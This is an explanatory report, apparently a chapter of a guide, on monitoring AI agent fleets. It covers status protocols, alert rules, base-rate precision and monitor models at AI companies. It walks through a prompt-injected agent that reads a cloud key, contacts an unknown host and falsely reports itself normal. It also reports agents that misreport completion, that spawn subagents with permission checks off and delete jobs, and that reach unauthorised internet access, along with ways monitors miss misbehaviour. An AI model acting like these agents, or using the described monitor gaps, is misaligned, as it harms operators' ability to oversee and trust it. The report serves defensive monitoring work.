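A crashed agent cannot report that it has crashed, and an agent following an attacker's instructions has no reason to report that it is doing so. The protocol therefore accepts reports from six sources: the agent itself, a supervisor program that runs its process, a guardrail that screens its output, an operator, a peer that works with it, and the status server. How the protocol handles conflicting reports depends on which dimension of the agent's status they describe.

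For lifecycle, a server's `unreachable` or a supervisor's `crashed` replaces the agent's own report until the agent sends a new message, which is good evidence that the process is running. For health, a peer's report appears beside the agent's own and does not replace it. If calls from three other agents to the notes agent have timed out, the operator sees those timeouts next to its own report of `healthy`. The draft leaves open whether several peers together should be able to change the health state.

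Governance follows a stricter rule, in which a state set by a guardrail or an operator overrides the agent's report, and only a source with equal or greater authority can clear it. An operator can lift a quarantine set by a guardrail, but a guardrail cannot lift one set by an operator, and the agent can lift neither. If the newest message always took effect, an agent under an attacker's control could end its own quarantine with one `state_change`. The drawback is that a guardrail's mistake stays in force until the guardrail or an operator corrects it.

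These rules depend on the server being able to identify the sender of each message. The server must check credentials, but version 0.1 does not specify how to issue or revoke them. Anyone who stole a guardrail's credential could clear the quarantines that guardrails had set. The protocol's `operator` label also covers software acting on a person's behalf, so a coordinating agent may have set a quarantine marked `operator` without any human yet being aware of it.

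### A compromised agent that reports itself healthy

The example of the notes agent's night from the previous section shows how the rules work together. The agent sends a heartbeat every ten seconds, at :00, :10, :20 and so on. In this version, the fleet also has a guardrail that checks contacts with new hosts.

| Time | What happens | What the operator sees for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| 02:13:00 | The agent opens a shared document that contains hidden instructions | `busy`, `healthy`, `normal` |
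| 02:14:07 | It reads the cloud key | No change |
| 02:19:40 | It contacts an unfamiliar file-sharing host | No change |
| 02:19:52 | The guardrail flags the contact | `busy`, `healthy`, `under-review`; set by guardrail, reason `suspected-prompt-injection` |
| 02:20:15 | The agent reports its governance state as `normal` | Still `under-review` |
| 02:21:30 | The operator quarantines the agent | `busy`, `healthy`, `quarantined`; set by operator |
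| 02:22:05 | The operator revokes the agent's credential for the status server | No change, but the last heartbeat is getting older |
| 02:22:25 | 25 seconds have passed since the last accepted heartbeat | `unreachable`, `quarantined`; last known task marked stale |

The screen shows no sign of trouble for almost seven minutes, by which time the key may already be gone. Without the guardrail, the agent could have appeared normal all night.

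The harness can accurately report `healthy` while the agent is following a stranger's instructions, because the model is still replying and the tools are still working. Only the message at 02:20:15 is an attempt to mislead. To send it, the agent would need the credential that its harness uses for status reports, which an agent with a shell may well be able to find.

The last two rows are easy to misread. Quarantine in the protocol is a label, and other software has to enforce it by refusing to assign the agent work or by cutting off its access. Revoking the status credential only makes the server reject the agent's reports. At 02:22:25 the agent may still be running or may have crashed, and the status would be `unreachable` in either case.

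### The cost of leaving out content

At 02:20 the operator can see that a guardrail suspects a prompt injection, but not which document, key or host is involved. Gosmar and colleagues deliberately keep such details out of status messages, which must not contain prompts, model output, user data or secrets. A reason should be a short code with at most a brief neutral description. This keeps the company's sensitive text off the status server, so the company can let more people see the dashboard. Access still needs limits, because an attacker could use the dashboard to learn which agents exist and when they fail.

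As a result, the operator cannot judge from the status screen whether the guardrail is right. The operator next filters the event table for `notes-17` from about 02:10 onwards and finds the credential read and the new host. That works only if both systems use the same identifier for the agent. Gosmar and colleagues suggest that later versions could link each status message to the task's trace, but version 0.1 does not, so the operator has to match the two by agent and time.

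### Push, polling and the Agent2Agent protocol

Under the protocol, agents push their state to the server and dashboards subscribe to the changes, so dashboards don't have to poll each agent. If five dashboards polled all 40 agents every ten seconds, the agents would answer 20 requests a second, whereas they send only four heartbeats a second in total, however many dashboards are watching. Polling can also miss short-lived states, such as an agent being `rate-limited` for 20 seconds between two checks a minute apart.

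Gosmar and colleagues add that a crashed agent cannot answer a poll. This argument is weaker, because the lack of an answer is itself informative, and Kubernetes relies on this. Polling also suits agents that the operator cannot modify, such as those another company runs.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent, the client, delegate a task to another without access to the other's tools, memory or plans. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes three ways to follow the task: polling, streamed updates, and a message to a web address that the client has registered. Polling works even from behind a firewall that blocks all incoming traffic. Streaming and messaging work only if the other agent supports them.

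Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists nine task states. `SUBMITTED` and `WORKING` cover active tasks, while `INPUT_REQUIRED` and `AUTH_REQUIRED` mean the agent has paused until it gets information or authorisation. `COMPLETED`, `FAILED`, `CANCELED` and `REJECTED` are final, and `UNSPECIFIED` means the state is unknown. ASP borrows most of these terms for its task dimension.

A2A has no equivalent of the other ASP dimensions, so a client has no standard way to find out whether the agent behind a `WORKING` task is stalled or quarantined. Status updates come from the agent doing the work, and no A2A rule lets a guardrail override them. A task may still be listed as `WORKING` long after its process has died if the server that reports its status is still running, so a well-designed client sets its own time limit.

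`AUTH_REQUIRED` is the state most likely to involve a person. The authorization request passes back along the chain of agents that delegated the task until it reaches someone who can decide. But *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (AGNTCY, 2026) points out that the specification does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. An operator who approves one download may not know whether the agent can use the same permission tomorrow.

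### When "completed" is only a claim

A `COMPLETED` status is usually based on the agent's own report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims with the actual state of a database in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, the agent had reported success in 75.8% of failures, so an operator who waited for a `FAILED` status would have missed about three-quarters of them. This is a share of failures only, so it does not mean that most tasks reported as complete had failed.

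Many false reports follow a good deal of real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. But it had put the work on a branch in the main repository, while the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a contributor's copy. In another case, an agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every result, but the page still requested only 100.

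When agents delegate work, unverified claims of completion can pass up the chain. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Claude Opus 5 sometimes relays subagents' claims to users without verifying them. A chain of three agents can therefore show `COMPLETED` at every level because of one unchecked claim by the lowest agent.

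It is safer to base the final state on something outside the agent. For the misplaced branch, a program could have checked whether the pull request had changed. Such checks are easy to write for tasks like that but much harder for a research summary, which somebody has to read.

### Green lights over a broken system

A version of this problem arose in cloud services long before it arose with AI agents. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo et al., 2017) describes faults that harm the applications running on a cloud service but that the service's own failure detectors don't detect. The paper recommends making the definition of failure more consistent across the parts of a system.

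*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents eight weeks of running a personal assistant built on OpenClaw, with about 40 scheduled jobs, and describes 22 failures that automated indicators missed at first. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, and nearly all of them kept passing during most of the incidents. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the assistant's output caught roughly 70% of them. Because the paper counts only failures of this kind, its figures don't show how often automated indicators work. They also come from a single system.

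In one incident, the agent finished a job and saved a note about it in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated this as an ordinary filename, but the software around it took any text in that file as a signal to start a heartbeat routine. The routine prompted the model to answer with a fixed code if nothing needed attention, and another component removed the code from outgoing messages. The user therefore received no replies for 13 hours, even though every component worked as designed. Wu fixed this by stopping the agent from writing to files that have a special meaning for the system.

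The monitoring failed too. A watchdog program meant to report other failures stopped running for seven days because nothing monitored it. A weekly review job always recorded in its status file that its model call had succeeded, whether or not it had. For months, 67 of the checks had been running an empty piece of code and passing every time.

Wu's remedies are easy to copy. The watchdog now regularly updates a file, and an independent job checks the file's age. Before relying on a new check, Wu breaks what it is meant to protect and confirms that the check fails. Wu also spends half an hour a week reading what the assistant sends, as an ordinary user would, and this still finds more silent failures than the automated checks do.

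## Alert rules and base rates: how recorded events become notifications

The operator noticed the notes agent's change of status at 02:19:52 only because the status screen was open. Otherwise, the operator would have needed an alert. Alerts need sensible rules, but even a good rule produces mostly false alarms if real problems are rare enough.

### From an event to a person

As rows arrive in the event table, a program checks them against a set of rules. Some rules look for an exact condition. Others compare a score with a threshold, and the score may come from a model that reads the agent's transcript. When a row satisfies a rule, the rule fires and creates an alert.

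One cause can set off many alerts, so the next step is to combine them. Prometheus' *Alertmanager* describes how a widely used alert-handling program groups alerts that share chosen fields into a single notification. If a poisoned web page leads 12 agents to contact the same host, the operator gets one message listing all 12 agents if alerts are grouped by host, but 12 messages if they are grouped by agent. The program can also mute some alerts while another is firing, so an alert about an outage at the model provider could suppress 40 alerts about stalled agents. An operator can also choose which alerts to silence for a set time, for example during maintenance.

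Each alert also needs a severity, which usually comes from whoever wrote the rule. The severity determines the route.

| Severity | Route | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Page to a phone, day or night | An agent reads a cloud key, then contacts an unfamiliar host |
| Needs work soon | Ticket in a queue | The harness has blocked 30 attempts by one agent to open the same file |
| Worth knowing | Daily digest | An agent used a tool that was not in its plan |

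Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter on alerts about service targets, bases an alert's severity on how fast damage builds up. It suggests paging someone when a service uses 2% of its monthly allowance of errors within an hour. An operator could apply the same threshold to an agent's monthly budget for model calls, since an agent spending at that rate would use it up in about two days. The method doesn't suit a leaked key, because one event does all the damage.

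The last step is to make sure that somebody responds. PagerDuty's *Escalation Policy Basics* explains how its commercial paging service immediately notifies the first person on a list, then notifies the next if nobody acknowledges the page before a timeout. The default timeout is 30 minutes, in which an agent in the illustrative fleet would make 15 more tool calls. Operators can shorten it to one minute if there is only one person at that level of the list.

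Acknowledging a page stops the escalation but does not resolve the incident or stop the agent. If someone acknowledges at 02:20 and falls asleep again, the service won't page the next person unless the incident triggers again. If nobody acknowledges, the service can go through the escalation list up to nine more times. After that, the incident stays assigned to the last person and the notifications stop, even though the agent may still be running.

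### What a usable alert contains

Google's handbook for engineers advises that every page should require an action that needs human judgment. Before adding a rule, an engineer should ask whether the action could wait until morning and whether software could safely take it instead.

To act, a person who has just woken up needs to know which agent is involved, what it did, whether the action went through and whether the agent is still running. For the notes agent, a usable page might look like this:

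```
URGENT    notes-17: new host contacted after reading a cloud key
02:14:07  read /home/agent/.aws/credentials (allowed)
02:19:40  first contact with dropfiles.example (allowed)
Rule      credential read, then new host within 10 minutes
Now       session s-4021 still running
Do        quarantine notes-17, replace the key, block the host
Records   link to session s-4021 from 02:10
```

Unlike the firewall alerts at Alibaba, this page identifies the agent. It also includes the file's name but leaves out the key, because notifications pass through email and phone services that the company may not control.

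### Four kinds of trigger

A fixed rule tests one event at a time. For example, an operator might ask for an alert whenever an agent outside the deployment team reads a cloud credential. Toruk's BekchiAI platform supports such rules, which allow, block or raise an alert on particular tools or host name patterns. Fixed rules are easy to understand but will miss anything their author didn't anticipate. Axelsson notes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that a more general rule catches more variants of an attack but also raises more false alarms.

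Another kind of trigger counts events over a period. One denied call means little, so a rule might fire only after ten denials on the same file within ten minutes. Graylog's *Sigma Rules*, a guide to a common format for detection rules, also describes counting distinct values, such as one account logging in from five countries. The equivalent for an agent would be reading five different credential files in one session. An agent that stops at nine denials, or spreads ten evenly over an hour, stays below the limit. Rules that require a problem to persist can also miss failures. Google gives the example of a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, which would never trigger an alert that requires ten minutes of continuous errors.

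A trigger can also compare an agent with its own past, which security researchers call anomaly detection. If the notes agent normally sends a few kilobytes a night and suddenly sends 400 megabytes, that is worth checking even if no rule covers file sizes. According to Axelsson, anomaly detection can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but an attacker may be able to gradually train the system to treat hostile activity as normal. In the results Axelsson reviewed, every anomaly detector raised false alarms at least ten times as often as an operator could tolerate. Those results are over 25 years old, but agents add another difficulty, because all 40 may start behaving differently on the same night when a company updates the underlying model. Google's handbook advises against alerts that fire only because something looks odd, except for security checks on very narrow parts of a system.

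The last kind of trigger depends on the order of events, each of which may be harmless alone. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* tests such a rule on an agent that handles computer incidents. The agent may make a risky repair only if an approval occurred within the last six steps and a checkpoint was saved within the last three. A step is either an attempted tool call, which the monitor holds while it checks the rule, or a successful completion.

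The test used seven scripted runs with 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. The monitor that checked the order of events let two unsafe requests through: a report to an unapproved address, and a report whose secret content had a false label. A second monitor, which read only the reports and their destinations, caught both but missed two repairs that had no valid approval. Together they stopped all six unsafe requests and blocked none of the 28 safe ones. The scripts and time limits were chosen for the test, so the result shows that the method works but does not give an error rate for real agents.

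The same experiments show that a rule about the order of events can easily fail when the record is missing information. If someone filters out diagnostic events to save space, an old approval looks recent because fewer steps seem to have passed since. When the researcher removed the label that showed which incident each event belonged to, an approval for one incident let the agent send a report about another. When the monitor received events from only one of two sources, it missed the approvals and blocked both legitimate reports.

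The SQL query that found the notes agent is a rule about the order of events. It becomes an alert if a program runs it every minute and sends any new result to the operator. Elastic's *Event correlation (EQL) rules*, a guide to similar rules in a commercial product, describes rules that can fire on a *missing* event, such as a login with no logout. A rule could also fire when a medical appointment is cancelled and no new one is booked.

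### Comparing plans with actions, and addresses with lookalikes

Toruk's platform has two checks designed specifically for agents. One compares the tools that an agent listed in its plan with the tools it then called. Suppose the notes agent plans to use `read_file` and `write_summary` but actually calls `read_file` and `http_post`. The platform sorts the tools into three sets:

- planned and used: `read_file`
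- used but not planned: `http_post`
- planned but not used: `write_summary`

An unplanned tool that can send data out is an obvious reason to look further. A planned tool that the agent never used may show that it skipped part of the work, which is useful to know if it reported the task as complete. But good agents change their plans when they learn something new, so many mismatches will be harmless. The comparison covers only the names of tools, so an agent that plans to use a shell can do almost anything with it and still match its plan.

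The other check labels near-copies of trusted host names as likely imitations. For each session, the platform builds a list of trusted hosts from the agent's plan and from visits to hosts that the operator has approved. It then compares other hosts with that list using the Levenshtein distance, which is the fewest characters one must add, remove or replace to turn one name into the other. For example, `examp1e.com`, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, has a distance of one from `example.com`.

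The check takes little computation, but it misses `example-login.com`, which is six characters away. It would also flag some unrelated short names, such as `ge.com` and `hp.com`, which differ by only two characters. More seriously, the agent's plan contributes to the trusted list, so an agent that reads hostile instructions before writing its plan can add the attacker's host to the list. Toruk leaves testing both checks on live deployments to future work, so neither has a measured false-positive rate.

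### How many alerts are real

Precision is the share of alerts raised by harmful events. It depends on the base rate *b* (the share of events that are harmful), the detection rate *d* (the share of harmful events that raise an alert), and the false-positive rate *f* (the share of harmless events that raise an alert).

Out of *N* events, *bN* are harmful, and *dbN* of those raise an alert. The other (1 − *b*)*N* events are harmless, and *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of them raise an alert anyway. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels the *N*:

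precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, which Axelsson applied to software that detects intruders in computer networks. He illustrates its surprising result with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

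The example fleet has almost the same base rate if three of its 28,800 daily tool calls are harmful, or one in 9,600. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the harmful calls.

| False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | All alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | 288 | about 291 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 28.8 | about 31 | 8.6% |
| 0.01% | 2.7 | 2.9 | about 6 | 48% |

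At a false-positive rate of 1%, an alert arrives every five minutes, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. Catching every harmful call would raise precision, the share of alerts that are real, only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision about ninefold. Because only 0.01% of the calls are harmful, a detector that never fired would be 99.99% accurate, so high accuracy doesn't show that a detector works.

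Axelsson's example was a small network that produced a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each affected about ten records. Axelsson treated every ten records as one event and assumed the detector missed nothing. Even then, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alerts to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of the alerts would be real.

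These results depend on a base rate that nobody knows for a real fleet. If an attack raised the number of harmful calls from three a day to 30, precision at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would rise from 8.6% to 48% with no change to the detector. Test results can also mislead, because test sets usually contain far more bad runs than an operator would see. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of about 97% or more for a detector of agent failures, on a test set where 87% of the runs failed. With a detection rate of 63% and a false-positive rate of 10%, precision would drop to 25% if one run in 20 failed, and to 6% if one in 100 did.

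*StepShield* (2026) compares two detectors of rogue agents on a test set in which 8.1% of cases were rogue. A language model acting as judge flagged 5.6% of the harmless cases, and 60% of its alerts were correct. A set of fixed patterns caught 86% of the rogue cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones, so only 9% of its alerts were correct. The language model did better, but only about 15% of its alerts would be correct if 1% of cases were rogue.

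### Scoring calls or whole sessions

Precision also depends on what counts as one event. Suppose the fleet's work divides into sessions of 20 calls, or 1,440 sessions a day, and the three harmful calls fall in three different sessions, so the base rate is one in 480. A detector that scores whole sessions, with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate, would raise about 17 alerts a day, and 16% of them would be real. Precision improves because the detector makes 1,440 judgments a day instead of 28,800, so it has fewer chances to raise a false alarm. If all three harmful calls fell in one session, precision would be about 6%.

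Flagging any session that contains a flagged call does not bring this benefit, because false alerts accumulate across calls. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the formula. If each of *n* harmless calls has an independent chance *f* of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A rate of 5% per call becomes 40% over 10 calls and 64% over 20. In the fleet, a rate of 1% per call becomes 18% per session, which means about 262 harmless sessions flagged each day and a precision of 1%.

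False alarms tend to cluster. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as an access token. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, scored each call before the second agent wrote anything. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe would flag 5% of harmless calls. Episodes in which the second agent never gave in typically had 23 calls. If false alarms were independent, about 69% of these episodes would have had at least one, but only 59% did. That rate may be acceptable if a flag only sends one call to a reviewer, but a system that halted the agent at every flag would stop most harmless episodes.

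About 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks. However, leaks made up around 2% of all calls in that test, about 200 times the fleet's base rate. At the fleet's base rate, the same detector would have a precision of less than 0.2%.

Scoring whole sessions delays alerts. At 30 calls an hour, a 20-call session lasts 40 minutes, so a detector that scores it only at the end may report a stolen key long after the theft. Rescoring the session after every call would shorten the delay, but each new score is another chance for a false alarm. The underlying question is how much data a detector must process before anyone can say it has missed an intrusion, which Axelsson called the unit of analysis problem.

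### Missed events and needless alerts

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real events. Raghav's original threshold caught 82% of the leaking calls. A stricter one, which flagged only about one harmless episode in 20, caught 26% of the leaking episodes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends setting the threshold according to how many alerts a team can handle. If the fleet's operator could review 20 alerts a day, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.06%.

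A threshold may also produce more false alarms in use than it was set to allow. Gao tested monitors with thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 10% of cases, and the actual rates were between 18.7% and 20.0%. By Gao's formula, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%. For a limit of 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000, or roughly two days of the fleet's sessions. Many calls from one task don't count as independent examples, and the limit is only reliable if the work stays similar after the test.

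Operators can tune individual rules instead of moving one threshold for everything. If the agents that deploy websites read cloud keys all day, an exception for them will remove many false alarms, but it will also hide an attacker who takes over one of those agents, which are probably the most valuable targets. Relaxing a rule temporarily can still be sensible. Google describes how engineers on its Bigtable storage service received so many alerts that they often missed the problems that affected users. They turned off the email alerts and temporarily lowered the performance target, which gave them time to fix the causes. A security team has less freedom to do this, since an attacker may act while the rule is relaxed.

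Severity levels can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose the fleet's operator keeps the detector that raises 291 alerts a day but sends pages only for the highest scores, which include half of the harmful calls and one in 10,000 harmless ones. The detector would trigger about four pages a day, a third of them real. The other 286 alerts would go into the daily digest, with about one real event among them. This is a reasonable use of the operator's attention, but the detector still produces the same number of false alarms. A harmful call that appears only in the digest may go unnoticed until the next morning, or permanently.

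Grouping has a similar effect. A single notification that covers 40 alerts is easier to read than 40 messages, but if 39 are harmless, the operator may dismiss the group without finding the one that isn't. Averages can hide even larger problems. Google warns that when engineers monitor several small services as one, a complete failure of one service may go unnoticed. If the harness denies all 30 calls that one agent makes in an hour, those denials are only 2.5% of the fleet's 1,200 calls, so a rule with a fleet-wide threshold of 5% would not fire.

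The alert software can also discard alerts. Prometheus lets operators limit how many alerts with the same name can be active, and drops any new ones beyond the limit. The limit keeps recipients from being flooded with alerts, but an attacker who can trigger enough harmless ones might use it to hide a real one. Prometheus counts the alerts it drops this way, so an operator can set another alert on that count.

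Better information can reduce both missed detections and false positives. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether language models could spot agent decisions that the user should know about. GLM-5.3 did better on all three benchmarks when its input was organised around evidence from the run instead of the raw record. On one, its detection rate rose from 46% to 54% and its false-positive rate fell from 36% to 16%. But on another benchmark, the same method raised GPT-5.6 Luna's false-positive rate from 52% to 58%. Researchers selected these samples for a test and they are not ordinary tool calls, but the false-positive rates are far above the 1% that already gave the fleet 291 alerts a day.

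A second detector helps most when it uses information the first does not. Raghav tried halting an agent only when both the probe and a separate text check flagged the same call. Both used the same input, and the best pairing caught nine of 38 leaking episodes, compared with ten for the probe alone. The two monitors in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* succeeded together because one tracked approvals and the other checked the reports. That system also blocked a request if *either* monitor flagged it, which catches more harmful actions but, on messier data, would add the two monitors' false alarms together.

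Operators can also delay their response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait after an intrusion signal, since acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting lets more evidence about an agent's activity arrive before anyone is paged. Paging only when the notes agent contacts the new host, rather than when it reads the credential, would avoid many false alarms but would be too late to stop that first contact.

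## Monitor models: how AI companies screen their own agents' transcripts

AI companies often use monitor models, which are language models that read an agent's actions or transcript and score them for risk, to make judgments that fixed rules can't. For example, a fixed rule can match the path of a credential file, but it can't determine whether the agent needed that file for its task.

### What a monitor model reads and returns

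Suppose the company with 40 agents adds a monitor model. To check the notes agent, a program sends the monitor the operator's instructions, the agent's tool calls and their results, along with guidance on what to flag. The results include the shared document that contained hidden instructions. From this, the monitor can infer that summarising notes doesn't require a cloud key, and that the request for the key came from the document, not the operator. The program may also send the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they act.

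A monitor can return a yes or no, a score, or a short report. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses models to review past ChatGPT conversations. For each problem, the reviewing model gives a diagnosis, quotes its evidence and rates the severity from 0 to 7. The quotations are especially useful because a person can check them against the record. GPT-5's severity ratings were closer to those of human experts than were those of o3 and o1, which are older and less capable models.

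Sheahan's method starts from conversations where the user seems increasingly unhappy, which are about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. An agent that works overnight usually has no user reacting to it, so its monitor has to rely on the agent's actions and their results.

OpenAI also screens the coding agents that its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reads each agent's tool use and reasoning after the session ends and sends suspicious cases to people for review. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has since widened the coverage.

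### Checking before or after an action

A real-time monitor can prevent harm because it checks each action before the harness executes it. But every action must wait for its check, and each false alarm interrupts useful work. If a check takes two seconds, the fleet's 28,800 daily calls add up to 16 hours of waiting, or 24 minutes a day for each agent. Most operators could accept that delay, so false alarms and computing costs are likely to matter more.

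After-the-fact monitoring, also called offline or asynchronous monitoring, works from stored records, so it can use a slower model and consider what happened next. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete some data, and the code deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained. Stored records also let a monitor look across many requests. Anthropic has caught several attacks that used stolen accounts or access keys only by comparing requests over time, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's document.

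The obvious drawback is that the harm may already be done. Anthropic accepts in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview, that after-the-fact monitoring is unsuitable for harm that nobody can reverse. For other harm, the company argues that a misbehaving model would probably act more than once, which gives the monitor several chances. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities to do something harmful and takes each one independently with probability *p*. The chance that it acts exactly once is:

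*np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that the model acts exactly once is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, where it is about 37% for large *n*. The chance that it never acts is then also about 37%, which leaves about 26% for acting at least twice. So only about 42% of models that act at least once would act again, and the share would be smaller for models that misbehave more rarely. The argument is therefore stronger for frequent misbehaviour than for rare misbehaviour.

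Anthropic added more real-time checks in August 2026, after its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Until August 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

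Ending the whole task is reasonable for a test, which someone can usually run again, but it would be a disruptive response to a false alarm ten hours into a customer's project. Claude Code's auto mode also checks actions before they run, but instead of ending the task, it denies the action, gives the agent the reason and lets it try something else. After three denials in a row, it prompts the user.

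### How much of the work Anthropic's monitors cover

Anthropic does most of its screening of internal agents after the agents have acted. In April, the company used Claude Opus 4.6 to monitor the agents used by most of its staff, and the share of traffic it checked varied by type. In the table, a reply is the text a model produces in one turn, including its reasoning and tool calls. The prompt is everything in the model's context when it wrote that reply.

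| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with written reasoning, from the most common agent harnesses | Reply only | All |
| Other replies with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Reply only | 5% |
| Tool calls that take actions, from the most common agent harnesses | Prompt and reply | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and reply | 0.2% |
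| Everything else | Prompt and reply | 0.02% |

Anything the reply-only monitor flags also goes to the monitor that reads prompts. Each prompt repeats earlier steps of the session, so a monitor that reads one call in four can still cover most of a long session. If the system picks calls independently, a session of 20 calls is almost certain to have at least one call checked at the 25% rate, and has about a 4% chance at the 0.2% rate.

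The August Risk Report gives the same sampling rates and names the newer Opus 4.8 as the model that reads prompts and replies. According to rud.is, about half of the text from the common agent harnesses reached this monitor at some point. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of agents built on its most advanced models.

One Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

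A monitor can also be off without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting disabled some of Anthropic's classifiers for traffic from outside contractors who rate Claude's answers. These classifiers block help with biological weapons, and the setting also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged. About 133 million exchanges went through during this period. Anthropic later reviewed the stored transcripts and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but for 11 months the lack of flags had not been evidence that the traffic was safe. Regularly sending a harmless test case that should raise a flag would probably have exposed the fault much sooner.

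Where the monitors run, they catch a good deal. The current version of the prompt-reading monitor flagged all five transcripts from an internal exercise in which staff played the attacker, while an earlier version that answered without reasoning first flagged four. The newer version also flags more ordinary traffic, 1% compared with 0.3%. On a difficult benchmark, it caught 87% of cases, but only 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless work (roughly 150,000 words) came first, which is a concern for agents that run for days. A METR staff member who spent three weeks testing the system also found weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed, and the best human-designed strategy went undetected almost every time.

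Anthropic nevertheless concluded in April that its monitoring would probably produce evidence of flagrant misbehaviour by its internal agents. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because the company discovered that roughly 141,000 test runs might have had unintended internet access only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look. Most of those runs were outside the monitoring described in April, so they are better evidence that coverage was poor than that the monitor reads transcripts badly. Either problem can allow misbehaviour to occur without an alert.

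### Cheap checks first

Running a capable model over everything is expensive. Many systems therefore use two-stage screening, in which a cheap check covers all the traffic and an expensive one covers only what the cheap check flags. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per item, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and the cheap check passes on a share *q*, the average cost per item is:

*c*₁ + *qc*₂

Suppose the fleet's cheap check flags 95% of harmful calls and 5% of harmless ones. The expensive model then reads only the flagged calls, about 1,443 a day instead of 28,800. If it catches 95% of the harmful calls it reads and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, the whole system catches 90% of harmful calls with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That produces about 31 alerts a day, as many as the single detector in the previous section, which had the same error rates. The expensive model can't correct the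 cheap check's misses because it never reads those calls.

Anthropic uses this two-stage arrangement in the classifiers that stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. These classifiers screen conversations, not agents' actions, but they show how much two-stage screening can reduce computation. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original version added 23.7% to the computation required, and the new one adds about 1%. The new system first uses a probe, which needs almost no extra computation because it reads internal activity that Claude already produces. A United Nations University article reports that the probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges for further screening.

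Two-stage screening explains only part of the saving in compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the new system, reports that it uses over 40 times less compute than running a full classifier on every exchange, and eight times less than a two-stage system without probes. Two-stage screening therefore cut compute about fivefold, and the probe accounts for the rest. When the first check passes on so few exchanges, the compute it uses becomes a large part of the total.

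In September 2026, Anthropic used the same approach to search old records for unauthorised internet access. It ran a simple scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs such as public network addresses and web addresses, then passed 9.2 million of them (1.9%) to Claude for a closer reading. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. One of the four happened in January but went unnoticed until August, partly because an earlier search had left out the transcripts that contained it.

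Operators can also save money by monitoring only where the risk is high. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend this, and suggest that an agent summarising meeting notes needs less monitoring than one running compliance checks on loan applications. That seems right in general, but the notes agent in the illustrative fleet could read a cloud key, so an operator who sets priorities this way should consider what each agent can access as well as its assigned task.

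### From a flag to a person

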